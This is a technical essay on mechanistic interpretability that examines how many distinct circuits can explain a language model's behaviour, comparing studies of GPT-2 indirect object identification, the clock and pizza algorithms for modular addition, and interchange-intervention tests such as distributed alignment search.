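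### Penalising overlap in GPT-2

Researchers can't list every circuit in a language model, but they can use a search method to find a circuit unlike the last one. Chen, Jin and colleagues did this with GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model, in *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026). Their main task was indirect object identification. Given "Friends Jason and Dustin found a necklace at the office. Dustin gave it to", the model should rank "Jason" above "Dustin" as the next word.

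They treated the model as a graph of about 32,500 connections between components and looked for small subgraphs that could do the task with every other connection set to zero. They call such a subgraph a sheaf. Their method gives each connection e an adjustable number l_e. The function σ(l_e) = 1/(1 + e^(−l_e)) turns this number into a value between 0 and 1, which is close to 1 when the method wants to keep the connection. Training adjusts these numbers to minimise a total loss while the model's own weights stay fixed:

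L = L_fidelity + λ_s L_sparsity + λ_c L_complete + λ_o L_overlap

- L_fidelity is high when the subgraph does the task badly.
- L_sparsity is the sum of σ(l_e) over all connections, divided by the number of connections, so it is high when the subgraph is large.
- L_complete is high when the rest of the model can still do the task without the subgraph.
- L_overlap is the sum of σ(l_e) over only the connections that earlier subgraphs used, divided by the number of connections in the whole graph.

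The λs set the weight of each term. In a graph of 100 connections, for example, any subgraph of ten has a sparsity loss of about 0.1. Choosing the same ten as an earlier subgraph adds an overlap loss of about 0.1, while choosing ten new ones adds almost nothing.

The method found two subgraphs, A with 1,158 connections and B with 1,289, that both chose the right name 100% of the time. They shared 96 of the 2,351 connections that appear in either (4.1%). Chen and colleagues describe this overlap as close to chance, though two random subgraphs of these sizes would share only about 46 connections. The overlap in components was much higher, at 64.2%, so the two subgraphs mostly used the same heads and MLPs but connected them differently.

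Without the penalty, two runs from different random starting points overlapped by 18.5%, which a researcher might take as a sign that the method was settling on one answer. On the other eight tests, which covered grammar and Python documentation, the penalty produced pairs with overlaps of 5.1% to 11.0% and accuracies of 91.3% to 100%.

### Twenty subgraphs and a shared core

Chen and colleagues then ran the penalised search 20 times on indirect object identification. The subgraphs averaged 929 connections and 99.6% accuracy. Together they contained 7,382 different connections, but only 11 appeared in all 20 subgraphs. Chen and colleagues concluded that the searches were not converging on a common core.

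The same numbers can support a different conclusion. The set of connections common to every subgraph inevitably shrinks as more subgraphs are added, and twenty random subgraphs of this size would almost certainly share none. Yet 11 connections appeared in every subgraph, even though the loss penalised their reuse, and that number did not change after the sixteenth run. Those 11 connections alone achieved more than 90% accuracy.

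Chen and colleagues searched within the 11 edges and found a chain of three that reached 86.7%. It runs from the input to the first MLP, then to head 7 in layer 10, and to the output. When they excluded all three edges from the search, they could no longer find a subgraph with more than 80% accuracy on the full task.

They did find accurate subgraphs without the chain after splitting the prompts by whether the recipient's or the giver's name comes first. They took this as evidence that no part of the chain is essential. But splitting the prompts makes the task easier. The answer is always the first name in one group and the second name in the other, so a subgraph could succeed by using position alone. Showing that the chain is replaceable would require a subgraph without it that succeeds on both groups together.

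### The subset-sum argument

Chen and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect many subgraphs with the same output. If each connection adds a fixed amount to the model's scores for the possible next words, the effect of a subgraph is the sum of its connections' contributions, and different sets of connections can have the same sum. For example, if four connections contribute 1, 2, 3 and 4, the first and last add up to 5, and so do the middle two, so two subgraphs with no connections in common have the same effect.

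The proof generalises this example in three steps:

1. It divides the range of possible sums into small boxes of width δ. If there are more subgraphs of a given size than boxes, at least two must fall into the same box, and their sums differ by at most δ.
2. It counts how many subgraphs could overlap heavily with any one subgraph. If a box contains more than that, some pair in the box must have a low overlap.
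3. It assumes that the model prefers its chosen word by a margin of at least γ. If a subgraph changes every score by less than γ/2, its top choice is the same as the model's.

The argument assumes that contributions add up, so the proof leaves out normalisation, which rescales the residual stream according to its total size. It also assumes that the sums are a good approximation for the subgraphs. That is reasonable when a change to the model is small, but these subgraphs omit about 96% of the model's connections.

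The theorem also relies heavily on the assumption that the subgraphs' scores stay close to the full model's, which the counting argument doesn't establish. Two subgraphs in the same box have scores close to each other, but both could be far from the full model's. For example, two useless subgraphs would match if both scored near zero.

The counting condition is also hard to meet. The proof counts one connection for each head and MLP, so GPT-2 Small has 156 connections and at most 2¹⁵⁶ subgraphs. Every extra prompt at least doubles the number of boxes, so the proof can guarantee a match only when there are fewer than 156 prompts. The finer graph used in the experiments would raise this limit. Matches can also exist without a guarantee, and the experiments are better evidence for them than the theorem is.

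### What works alone and what the network uses

Chen and colleagues conclude that the different subgraphs are all active when the model runs normally. But a subgraph that works when everything else is set to zero may not be one the intact network uses.

Consider a network with three hidden neurons, u, v and w, that each copy an input a, which is 0 or 1. The output is u + v − w, which equals a. If we set v and w to zero, u alone gives the right output, and if we set u and w to zero, v alone does. These two circuits have no hidden neurons in common. But if we set only u to zero, w cancels v and the output is always 0, which is wrong when a is 1. The same happens if we set only v to zero, because w then cancels u, so neither u nor v can serve as a backup for the other.

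The GPT-2 subgraphs behave similarly. Without subgraph A, the rest of the model chose the right name only 46.2% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. Yet it still contained 1,193 of the 1,289 connections in subgraph B, which had scored perfectly in isolation. The 96 missing connections may have been essential to B, or the roughly 30,000 other active connections may have interfered. This result is partly due to the search itself, since L_complete favours subgraphs whose removal breaks the task.

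The three-connection chain is another example. Cutting any one of its connections in the otherwise intact model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, while cutting any two reduced it to about 31%. The chain is therefore not the model's only route to the answer, because if it were, cutting one connection would do as much damage as cutting two.

The chain may even use a different algorithm in isolation. An attention head weights earlier tokens by comparing "queries" with "keys", and then copies information from their "values". The chain supplies only the values. With no input to its queries or keys, the head weights all the tokens equally. The giver's name appears twice in each prompt and the recipient's once, so the chain could succeed by selecting the name that appears less often. In the intact model, the head's queries and keys also receive input, so it can weight some tokens more than others.

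The choice of replacement value also affects how many rivals a search finds. Chen and colleagues repeatedly ran ACDC, a method that removes connections one at a time, changing only the order in which it considered the attention heads. When they replaced the removed connections with activations from altered prompts, 174 of the 608 connections found in at least one run were found in every run, or 29%. When they used zeros, 302 of 6,951 were, or 4%. Some of the variety under zero ablation may therefore come from putting the network in a state it never normally reaches.

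### Wider inputs as a first filter

The easiest way to narrow a list of rivals is to compare their outputs with the network's on more inputs. A description is observationally faithful over a set of inputs if it gives the same output as the network on all of them. This property concerns only outputs, and it depends on which inputs the set includes.

As an example, combine the two XOR networks into one with four hidden neurons and the output h₁ − 2h₂ + g₁ + g₂. An output above ½ still counts as 1. The counting half (h₁ and h₂) and the difference half (g₁ and g₂) are both perfect circuits on the four XOR inputs, and even their numerical outputs are identical there. Other inputs separate them:

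| Input | Whole network | Counting half | Difference half |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 2, counts as 1 | 1, counts as 1 | 1, counts as 1 |
| (½, ½) | 1, counts as 1 | 1, counts as 1 | 0, counts as 0 |
| (0, 3) | 2, counts as 1 | −1, counts as 0 | 3, counts as 1 |
| (0.3, 0) | 0.6, counts as 1 | 0.3, counts as 0 | 0.3, counts as 0 |

The input (½, ½) favours the counting half, while (0, 3) favours the difference half. On (0.3, 0), a slightly noisy version of (0, 0), both halves disagree with the network. Neither half is consistently better across these tests, and the network uses both.

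Testing the rival descriptions on an ever wider range of inputs won't settle which to choose, because training may not have constrained what the network does on unusual inputs. If an XOR network was trained only on 0s and 1s, its response to (0, 3) is a side effect of the weights it learned for those inputs, and a description of how it computes XOR need not predict that response. The researcher should therefore decide which inputs the description has to cover before looking at the results.

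For language models, researchers can widen the inputs by changing the wording, the subject matter or the number of people in the prompt. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) did this by finding circuits on 600 prompts from one variant of a task and testing them on 200 prompts from another. The circuits often failed on the new variant. A circuit that fails this way doesn't describe the whole task, but it may still be right for the original variant, because the model may handle the two differently.

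Comparing outputs more closely also helps. Chen and colleagues ran a method called Edge Pruning with two objectives. The two least similar circuits from different random starts overlapped by 6.4% when circuits only had to pick the right name, and by 34.0% when they had to match the model's probabilities for every possible next word. The stricter objective rejects circuits that pick the right name but give other words the wrong probabilities, though it may also keep connections unrelated to the task.

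### Why exhaustive search fails in large models

The XOR network's 18 connections have 262,144 subsets. GPT-2 Small, which is tiny by current standards, has 32,500 connections and therefore 2³²⁵⁰⁰ subsets, a number with almost 10,000 digits. The number of subsets with exactly 1,158 connections, the size of subgraph A, still has more than 2,000 digits.

Testing connections one at a time is much faster but can miss circuits, because the effect of removing one part depends on which others remain. In the network with output u + v − w, suppose a search tries each neuron once and removes it if the output still counts as correct. If it tries u, then v, then w, it removes only w. If it starts with w, it ends with v alone if it tries u next, or u alone if it tries v next. ACDC works in much the same way, which is why the order of the attention heads affected its results.

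Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham studied this problem mathematically in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2025) and an earlier paper. Méloux and colleagues cite their work as showing that listing all circuits in a complex model is computationally intractable and that many questions about a network's internals are inherently hard. Faster computers would not solve the problem, because the computation required grows too quickly with the size of the network.

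Even if every connection added a fixed amount to the output, finding a set of connections that adds up to a given total would be the subset-sum problem, which has no known method that is fast in every case. Real connections also interact. Hardness results like this one make a failed search weak evidence that no rival description exists, but they concern the worst case, so they don't rule out fast methods for particular networks.

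### A practical search procedure

Since a complete list is out of reach for a large model, the aim is to search in enough different ways that an obvious rival would probably turn up. One reasonable procedure is:

1. Write down the behaviour, the inputs the description must cover, the score that counts as a pass, and the values that will replace the removed parts. Changing any of these later changes which candidates count as rivals.
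2. Test the search on a small network that allows exhaustive enumeration, and check how many of the known circuits it finds.
3. Run a circuit-first search several times. Change the random starting point, the order in which it considers components, and details of the prompts that shouldn't matter, such as names. Keep every circuit that passes.
4. Add a penalty for reusing connections from earlier circuits, and increase it until accuracy falls below the pass mark. If possible, use a second search method too.
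5. Interpret each circuit in more than one way, including with different cut-offs for the same neuron. Separately, write down several algorithms for the task and look for each one in the whole network, because the circuit-first search may have removed the parts that carry it.
6. Score each circuit with only its chosen connections active. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* found that leaving on every outgoing connection from the chosen components could raise accuracy by up to 85 percentage points, which hides differences between circuits.
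7. Repeat the scoring with a different replacement value, such as activations from other prompts in place of zeros. Mark any circuit that passes only with zeros, because it may not describe the intact network.
8. Test the remaining candidates on the wider inputs chosen at the start, and record where each one fails. Keep a circuit that fails only on one variant of the task as a possible description of the others.
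9. Record how many new connections or algorithms each run adds, and continue until new runs add very little. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, the twentieth subgraph still contained 141 connections that none of the first 19 had used, so 20 runs had not exhausted the alternatives.

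## Deciding whether two descriptions really disagree

A thorough search can leave a researcher with dozens of candidate descriptions, some of which make the same claim in different words. Two descriptions disagree only if they predict different values for some internal state or different results from some intervention. To apply this test, the researcher lists what each description predicts: the value of every variable on every input, where the network holds it, and the output after each possible intervention. The next step is to look for a translation between the lists:

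- If a one-to-one translation matches every state and every intervention, the descriptions are notational variants.
- If the translation loses information in one direction but the remaining predictions still match, one description is a coarser version of the other, and both can be true.
- If neither kind of translation exists, some state or intervention separates the descriptions, and they are rivals.

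### Labels, bases and levels of detail

Swapping a variable's labels, 0 and 1, can change which logic gate appears in a formula without changing what the formula predicts, but this is usually easy to spot. A change of basis is harder to recognise. Suppose two neurons hold the numbers a and b. One description uses a and b as its variables, while another uses their sum, s = a + b, and their difference, d = a − b. Each pair of values determines the other, and raising a by 2 is the same intervention as raising both s and d by 2. The descriptions would disagree if the first included the claim that later neurons use only a, and the second the claim that they use only s. Raising a by 1 and lowering b by 1 would then test which claim is right, because this changes a but leaves s unchanged.

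Descriptions can also agree at one level of detail and disagree at another. The decimal and binary cash registers, for example, both add, but their intermediate states differ. Researchers have argued over a similar case in neural networks since 2023.

### The clock algorithm

Addition modulo p keeps only the remainder after division by p, so 10 + 3 = 1 modulo 12. Small networks can learn this task perfectly, and in two well-known descriptions of how they do it, the network first places the numbers on a circle. The number a goes at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/p and k is a whole number called the frequency. On a clock face, p is 12, k is 1 and each step is 30 degrees. The network stores the position as the coordinates (cos wa, sin wa).

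The "clock" algorithm, which Neel Nanda and colleagues identified in a small transformer, adds the two angles. It does this by multiplying coordinates:

- cos(w(a + b)) = cos wa × cos wb − sin wa × sin wb
- sin(w(a + b)) = sin wa × cos wb + cos wa × sin wb

The network then gives every possible answer c a score:

cos(w(a + b)) × cos wc + sin(w(a + b)) × sin wc = cos(w(a + b − c))

The score is 1 when c is the right answer and lower otherwise. Attention makes the multiplication possible because an attention head multiplies content from one token by a weight that depends on other tokens.

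### The pizza algorithm

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes an algorithm that finds the point halfway between the two numbers on the circle, without multiplying its inputs. On a clock face, 1 and 3 add up to 4, and their midpoint lies in the direction of 2. The numbers 7 and 9 also add up to 4 on the clock, but their midpoint lies in the opposite direction, towards 8. Every pair that adds up to 4 has its midpoint on the line through 2 and 8. The network therefore has to compute which line the midpoint is on, and the regions around these lines look like slices of pizza.

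In coordinates, the midpoint is

cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

This has half the angle that the network needs, and the factor in front may be negative. Absolute values solve both problems, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t for every t (the error is never more than about 0.17). If the midpoint is (x, y), then:

- |x| − |y| ≈ |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b))
- (|x + y| − |x − y|)/√2 ≈ |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × sin(w(a + b))

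ReLU neurons can compute these, since |x| = max(0, x) + max(0, −x). Scoring each answer as before gives |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)), which is the clock's score multiplied by a factor that depends on the distance between a and b.

Zhong and colleagues found that real networks use a more complicated combination than these two formulas. They also proved that the factor cos(w(a − b)/2) appears in any weighted sum of the four input coordinates that treats a and b alike. They therefore defined the pizza algorithm by its scores rather than by one particular set of absolute values. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that they listed the MLP's outputs for all inputs, which confirms that it doubles the angle but doesn't explain how. Several finer descriptions of that step may still be possible.

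### Where their predictions differ

One of the networks that Zhong and colleagues trained to add modulo 59 used circles with frequencies 17, 3 and 44. The pairs (10, 10) and (23, 56) both add to 20 modulo 59. The table gives the score of the correct answer, assuming the circles have equal weight.

| Input pair | Clock, each circle | Pizza, k = 17 | Pizza, k = 3 | Pizza, k = 44 | Clock total | Pizza total |
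|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 10) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| (23, 56) | 1 | 0.03 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 3 | 0.90 |

On the first circle, 23 and 56 are almost opposite each other, so their midpoint is near the centre and hardly helps distinguish the answers. The other two circles distinguish them well enough that the correct answer still has the highest pizza score, though the runners-up, 0 and 40, are close behind at 0.82.

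The two algorithms are therefore input-output equivalent if the output is the chosen answer, but not if it is the full set of scores. They also differ in the state the network reaches after combining a and b. In the clock algorithm, this state depends only on the sum, so replacing the state for (10, 10) with the one for (23, 56) changes nothing. In the pizza algorithm, the same swap lowers the correct answer's score from 3 to 0.90.

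Doubling the midpoint's angle gives the angle of the sum, so one could treat the clock as a coarser version of the pizza that leaves out the midpoint's distance from the centre. Because that distance affects the scores, the coarser description could correctly predict which answer the network chooses without predicting how strongly the network prefers it.

### The 2023 measurements

Zhong and colleagues compared a standard one-layer transformer with one whose attention was constant, so it could add information from the two tokens but not weight it. They measured two properties:

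- *Gradient symmetricity* compares how a score responds to small changes in the first number's embedding (the vector that represents it) and in the second's. In the pizza algorithm the responses are identical, because only the sum of the embeddings matters. In the clock algorithm they usually differ.
- *Distance irrelevance* is the typical spread of correct-answer scores among pairs with the same difference, a − b, divided by the spread among all pairs. It is low if the difference largely determines the score, as in the pizza algorithm.

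| Measure | Constant attention | Standard attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 99.37% | 33.36% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |

"The Clock and the Pizza" concluded that the constant-attention network used the pizza algorithm and the standard one used the clock. In the constant-attention network, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the scores from each isolated circle, compared with about 75% for the clock formula. With only one circle, that network was 32.8% accurate overall and 0% accurate for certain differences between the inputs a and b. With three circles, it was 91.4% accurate.

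The evidence for the clock was weaker. If a network followed the clock formula exactly on a single circle, its gradient symmetricity would be cos(w(a − b)) for each pair (a, b), which averages zero over all pairs. The standard network's gradient symmetricity was 33%, between the clock's 0% and the pizza's 100%. Attention multiplies only approximately, so some departure from the formula is unsurprising.

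Zhong and colleagues also trained networks with attention partway between constant and standard. The measurements shifted from pizza to clock as attention became stronger, and wider networks needed stronger attention to shift. The researchers suggested that some networks combine both algorithms, using different circles for each. Many networks fitted neither description. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers had circular embeddings, as did 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. The others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves.

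### A common template

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that the clock and the pizza are two versions of one more abstract algorithm. They base this algorithm on the Chinese remainder theorem, which says that a number can be identified by its remainders for several divisors with no common factor. For example, 10 is the only whole number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13.

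A network that adds modulo 59 can't split the problem up exactly like this, because 59 is prime. Instead, each circle narrows down the answer to a group of neighbours, which McCracken and colleagues call an approximate coset. On the circle with frequency 17, numbers that differ by 7 are neighbours, because 17 × 7 = 119, which is one more than a multiple of 59. On the circle with frequency 3, numbers that differ by 20 are neighbours. The five numbers centred on 20 are:

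- 6, 13, 20, 27 and 34 for frequency 17
- 39, 0, 20, 40 and 1 for frequency 3

Only 20 is in both groups. Real networks add up scores, so numbers that score well on several circles get higher totals, but no number is ruled out completely.

McCracken and colleagues prove that, in a model with randomly chosen, equally weighted frequencies, the number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. By their formula, four frequencies are enough for modulus 59, and six for modulus 590, to give at least an even chance that the right answer outscores every other by more than a tenth of its own score. In their experiments, the number of frequencies in trained networks also grew roughly logarithmically.

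In MLPs and transformers with one to four layers, each first-layer neuron's input was usually close to the sum of one wave in *a* and one wave in *b*, both with the same frequency. Replacing the neurons with fitted waves of this kind did not reduce accuracy in many of the training settings tested. Later transformer layers also needed waves in *a* + *b*.

The template describes how a network combines circles but not how it computes the result on each one. It therefore shows that the clock and the pizza agree at a coarse level, but it doesn't show that they are notational variants.

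| Step | Clock | Pizza | Do they agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Represent the inputs | Points on several circles | Points on several circles | Yes |
| Combine the two inputs | Add angles by multiplying | Take the midpoint, then use absolute values | No |
| Score an answer on one circle | cos(w(a + b − c)) | The same, times \|cos(w(a − b)/2)\| | Only in which answer is best |
| Combine the circles | Add up the scores | Add up the scores | Yes |

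McCracken and colleagues accept that very different circuits can implement the template. The template is therefore useful for comparing networks, but not for finding out whether a particular network multiplies or averages.

### Whether trained networks use the clock

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) go further, arguing in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* that both architectures Zhong and colleagues compared use the pizza's midpoint and that the clock does not arise in practice.

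Their argument starts from the first-layer neurons. Each receives approximately cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ), where φ and ψ shift the two waves. If φ = ψ in every neuron, the inputs to all the neurons with the same frequency depend on two numbers, cos wa + cos wb and sin wa + sin wb, which are twice the midpoint's coordinates. If φ and ψ vary independently, the inputs depend on four numbers, which give the positions of a and b separately. The layer does not receive the clock's angle sum in either case.

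Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues downloaded a clock network and a pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published. For one frequency in each network, two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variation in the neurons' inputs, and the points formed a filled disc in both networks, whereas the clock's angle sums would have formed a ring. They also trained 703 networks of each architecture and recorded which input pair activated each neuron most. Both kinds of transformer mostly had pairs with a close to b, as they should if φ = ψ. A statistical measure of the distance between the two transformer distributions was 0.03, compared with 0.17 to 0.20 between either one and that of a network that kept the two embeddings separate.

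This is more direct evidence than the 2023 measurements because it concerns the state on which the two algorithms disagree. But it doesn't show that the architectures are identical. The same statistical measure gave a distance of 0.78 between the transformers' gradient symmetricities. Some neurons in the standard transformers also responded to a wave in a + b, which suggests that attention does some multiplication. Most plausibly, these standard transformers mainly use the midpoint and add a weaker clock-like component. All five researchers who proposed the common template also worked on this paper, so it is not an independent check of their view.

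### Different circuits for common and rare words

Apparent disagreements between circuits are often about which connections matter. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tested whether such differences reflect different computations, using a word-copying task. Each prompt contained five words, a target word, ten other words and then the first five again, and the model had to produce the target. The researchers used four sets of words, from rare to common, and a fifth that reflected how often words occurred in the training data. They ran the circuit search ACDC three times on each set in five Pythia models, from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits.

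At first, the circuits seemed to specialise. In all five models, circuits for the same set of words overlapped slightly more than circuits for different sets. In the largest model, the overlap was 38.5% within a set and 36.6% between sets. In that model, circuits found with rarer words scored 92.1% on common words, while circuits found with common words scored only 71.7% on rarer ones.

To see whether the differences mattered, the researchers separated the connections found for all five sets from the rest. In the largest model, this universal core alone was right about 12% of the time. Adding the connections specific to one set raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on that set and 73.3 on the others. Adding the same number of random connections raised it by one point. The gain on the other sets was 97% of the gain on the original set. This ratio was 81% in the smallest model and between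 93% and 96% in the other three.

The researchers describe the added connections as ones found for a single set, but in every model the gain equals the whole gap between the core and the full circuit. They also report that such connections contribute almost nothing once those shared by most sets are present. The added group may therefore have included some shared connections, which would make the result weaker evidence about connections specific to one set.

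Another result avoids this problem. Connections found for at least three of the five sets closed at least 99% of the accuracy gap between the universal core and the full circuit in every model above 70 million parameters. Just 1% to 2% of the connections found for only one set appeared in all three runs of the search.

Repeated searches on the same words also produced different circuits. In the largest model, only 21% to 27% of the connections appeared in all three runs, yet circuits from one run worked about equally well on another run's test data. Most of the attention heads known to copy were in the universal core. Internal states also proved interchangeable when swapped between word sets, which is better evidence of a common computation than matching accuracy alone.

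### Counting only the selected connections

These comparisons use edge-level evaluation, which keeps active only the connections the search selected. Source-level evaluation keeps active every outgoing connection from the chosen components, so information can also travel along connections the search rejected. Accuracy for the universal cores was 12–62% with edge-level evaluation and 51–99% with source-level evaluation.

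A test that never finds a difference would make all circuits look interchangeable, so the researchers added a positive control. They trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, depending on a cue in the prompt: copy a token from the prompt, or ignore the rest of the prompt and give a memorised answer. In six of the models, ablations confirmed that the two rules relied on different groups of components. The same sequence of tests then detected differences in both the structure and the function of the circuits.

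The main result has limits, which the researchers state:

- Depending on the model, the transfer test could reliably detect an advantage on a circuit's own word set only if it was at least 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points.
- The circuits treated all positions in the prompt together and each component as a whole, so the model could still specialise by position or by feature within a component.
- A second task, making verbs agree with their subjects, gave similar results, but the researchers repeated only the main structural and transfer tests on it.

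The circuits still have different connections, but that is poor evidence that they implement different algorithms. The same caution applies to Chen and colleagues' GPT-2 subgraphs, which have little overlap.

### Equivalence through implementations

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose that two interpretations are equivalent if every network correctly described by one is also correctly described by the other. They call the networks that an interpretation correctly describes its implementations. The definition doesn't require a translation between the two interpretations, but it depends on a chosen level of detail, because Sun and Toneva found that ignoring the level led to absurd results.

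Nobody can list every implementation, so they estimate equivalence by comparing networks. Their algorithm, Congruity, takes two networks whose interpretations may be unknown and repeats these steps:

1. Make two variants of each network by changing components outside the circuit for the task. These changes should leave the interpretation intact.
2. Record the variants' hidden states on the same inputs, and measure how well a linear function can convert one variant's states into another's. A change of basis therefore doesn't count as a difference.
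3. Take a variant of the first network and check whether it is at least as similar to its sibling as to a variant of the second network. If so, add 1 to the total. Do the same starting from the second network.

After n rounds with a total of s, the score is 1 − |s/n − 1|. If siblings are always more similar to each other over 100 rounds, the total is 200 and the score is 0. If the algorithm can't distinguish siblings from outsiders, the total should be about 100 and the score about 1.

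Sun and Toneva first tried this on a task with known answers, deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms, four that sort the list and two that look for duplicates by counting, and made 100 networks for each. Scores were high between networks with the same algorithm, averaged 0.43 between networks with different sorting algorithms, and averaged 0.01 between sorting and counting networks, so the score also reflected how closely the algorithms were related.

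Sun and Toneva then compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on indirect object identification. Scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families but only 0.13 between them. This agrees with earlier circuit studies, which found one mechanism across the Pythia models and another in GPT-2. But the earlier studies are not an independent check, because Sun and Toneva used the circuits from them to decide which components to change. Two Pythia models also scored unexpectedly high against particular GPT-2 models, and they could not explain why.

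In a third study, they compared how GPT-2 identifies parts of speech with how it predicts the next token. The score was 0.48 for all tokens and significantly higher for full stops, question marks, exclamation marks and closing brackets or quotation marks. They expected this, since predicting these tokens depends heavily on grammar. A score of 0.48 is hard to interpret by itself, though, because it is higher than the average score between sorting algorithms known to differ. Scores from different tasks may not be comparable.

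Congruity also depends on the assumption that changing unimportant components produces a fair sample of an interpretation's implementations. If several circuits fit a network, the choice of circuit determines which components count as unimportant, and so which variants are compared. The algorithm never uses a written interpretation, so it can't determine which of two descriptions of a single network is right.

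The definition itself is more useful for comparing written descriptions, because a single counterexample shows that they differ. The counting network is such a counterexample for the two XOR formulas.

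## Testing rival algorithms by swapping internal states

Once researchers know that two descriptions disagree, they can test them with interchange interventions. They have to choose the inputs and where to swap internal states, and a bad choice of either can lead them to accept a wrong algorithm or reject a correct one.

### Causal abstraction and its score

Let N be the network, A the algorithm and τ the alignment map. N_i(x) stands for the states that N reaches on input x while intervention i holds some of its neurons at chosen values. In the theory that Geiger and colleagues set out, A is a causal abstraction of N under τ if this equation holds for every input x and every intervention i that τ can translate:

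τ(N_i(x)) = A_{τ(i)}(τ(x))

On the left side, we intervene on the network and then translate the result. On the right side, we translate the input and the intervention and then run the algorithm. The two results must match.

The interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) turns this condition into a score. Suppose a description places the algorithm's variable X in a group of neurons Z. With n inputs, there are n² ways to choose a base b and a source s, and the formula is

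IIA = (1/n²) × Σ match(b, s)

The sum runs over all pairs. match(b, s) is 1 if the network's output after swapping Z agrees with the algorithm's output after swapping X, and 0 otherwise. Swaps with several sources work the same way.

When there are too many pairs to run, researchers sample them, and the general definition lets them weight some pairs more than others. The score therefore depends on the choice of pairs as well as on the network. For instance, when the base and source inputs are the same, the swap changes nothing, so the pair only tests whether the network and the algorithm give the same output for that input.

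### Choosing swaps that separate the XOR formulas

In the counting network, h₁ = max(0, a + b) and h₂ = max(0, a + b − 1). The output counts as 1 if h₁ − 2h₂ is above ½, and as 0 otherwise. Suppose two researchers agree that h₁ carries a variable of an XOR formula but disagree about which one. The first proposes a OR b, from the not-both formula. The second proposes a AND NOT b, from the one-alone formula. Each assumes that the rest of the network carries the formula's other variable. One swap goes like this:

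1. Run the network on the source input (0,1) and record h₁, which is 1.
2. Run it on the base input (1,0). Here h₁ is 1, h₂ is 0 and the output is 1.
3. Run the base again with the recorded value written into h₁. The output is still 1.
4. Work out the first researcher's prediction. On the source, a OR b is 1, and on the base, a AND b is 0. The formula gives 1 AND NOT 0, which is 1.
5. Work out the second researcher's prediction. On the source, a AND NOT b is 0, and on the base, b AND NOT a is also 0. The formula gives 0 OR 0, which is 0.

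The network's output matches the first prediction, not the second. If the source had been (0,0), both variables would have been 0 there, so both researchers would have predicted 0 and the swap could not have distinguished the two algorithms.

| Base | Source | If h₁ carries a OR b | If h₁ carries a AND NOT b | If h₁ has no effect | Counting network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,0) | (0,1) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
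| (1,0) | (0,0) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| (0,0) | (1,1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The first row counts against the second researcher but by itself gives the first little support, because the output would also be 1 if h₁ did nothing. The last row is better evidence for a OR b. Both of its inputs normally give 0, but the swap raises h₁ − 2h₂ to 2, which counts as an output of 1, as only the first researcher predicted.

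Averaging over random pairs hides the difference between the two hypotheses. There are 16 ways to pair the four inputs, and the hypotheses predict the same output for 10 of them. The counting network matches the first hypothesis on all 16 pairs and the second only on those 10, so the second has an IIA of 62.5% overall but 0% on the six pairs where the predictions differ. Someone who tested only the second hypothesis might take the 62.5% as partial support, although it comes entirely from pairs where both hypotheses make the same prediction.

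If two algorithms disagree on a share d of the test pairs, their interchange intervention accuracies (IIAs) can't differ by more than d. For example, if they disagree on 5% of random pairs and one of them is exactly right, the other still scores 95%. Researchers should therefore work out every candidate's predictions first, which doesn't require running the network. They can then test the pairs on which the candidates differ, preferably including some where each candidate predicts something other than the normal output for the base input.

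### Distributed alignment search

So far the variable had a neuron to itself. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give a small example in which looking at single neurons leads to the wrong conclusion. Their network computes p AND q from two hidden neurons:

- h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q
- h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q

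The answer is True if h₁ + h₂ is above 1.8. The proposed algorithm stores p and q in separate variables, then combines them. The obvious guess is that h₁ carries p and h₂ carries q.

With the base (0,1) and the source (1,1), replacing p with its source value makes both variables 1, so the algorithm predicts True. In the network, h₁ from the source is 0.60 and h₂ from the base is 0.94. Their sum is 1.54, and the network answers False. The guess about location is therefore wrong, but a random test could easily miss the error because the other 15 swaps of h₁ all give the predicted result, for an IIA of 94%.

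The weights in this network turn the point (p, q) through 20 degrees. Turning it back gives two new coordinates:

- y₁ = 0.94h₁ + 0.34h₂, which equals p
- y₂ = −0.34h₁ + 0.94h₂, which equals q

If we swap y₁ and then convert back to h₁ and h₂, the sum is 1.88 and the answer is True. Every other swap also works. The algorithm was right, but its variables lay along directions that combine both neurons.

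In a larger network nobody knows the angle in advance. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns it:

1. Choose an algorithm, a layer, and the number of dimensions each variable may occupy.
2. Start with some rotation of the layer's activations.
3. For many pairs of inputs, rotate the base and source activations, copy the chosen dimensions from source to base, rotate back and finish the run.
4. Compare the network's output with the algorithm's prediction, and adjust the rotation by gradient descent to reduce the difference.

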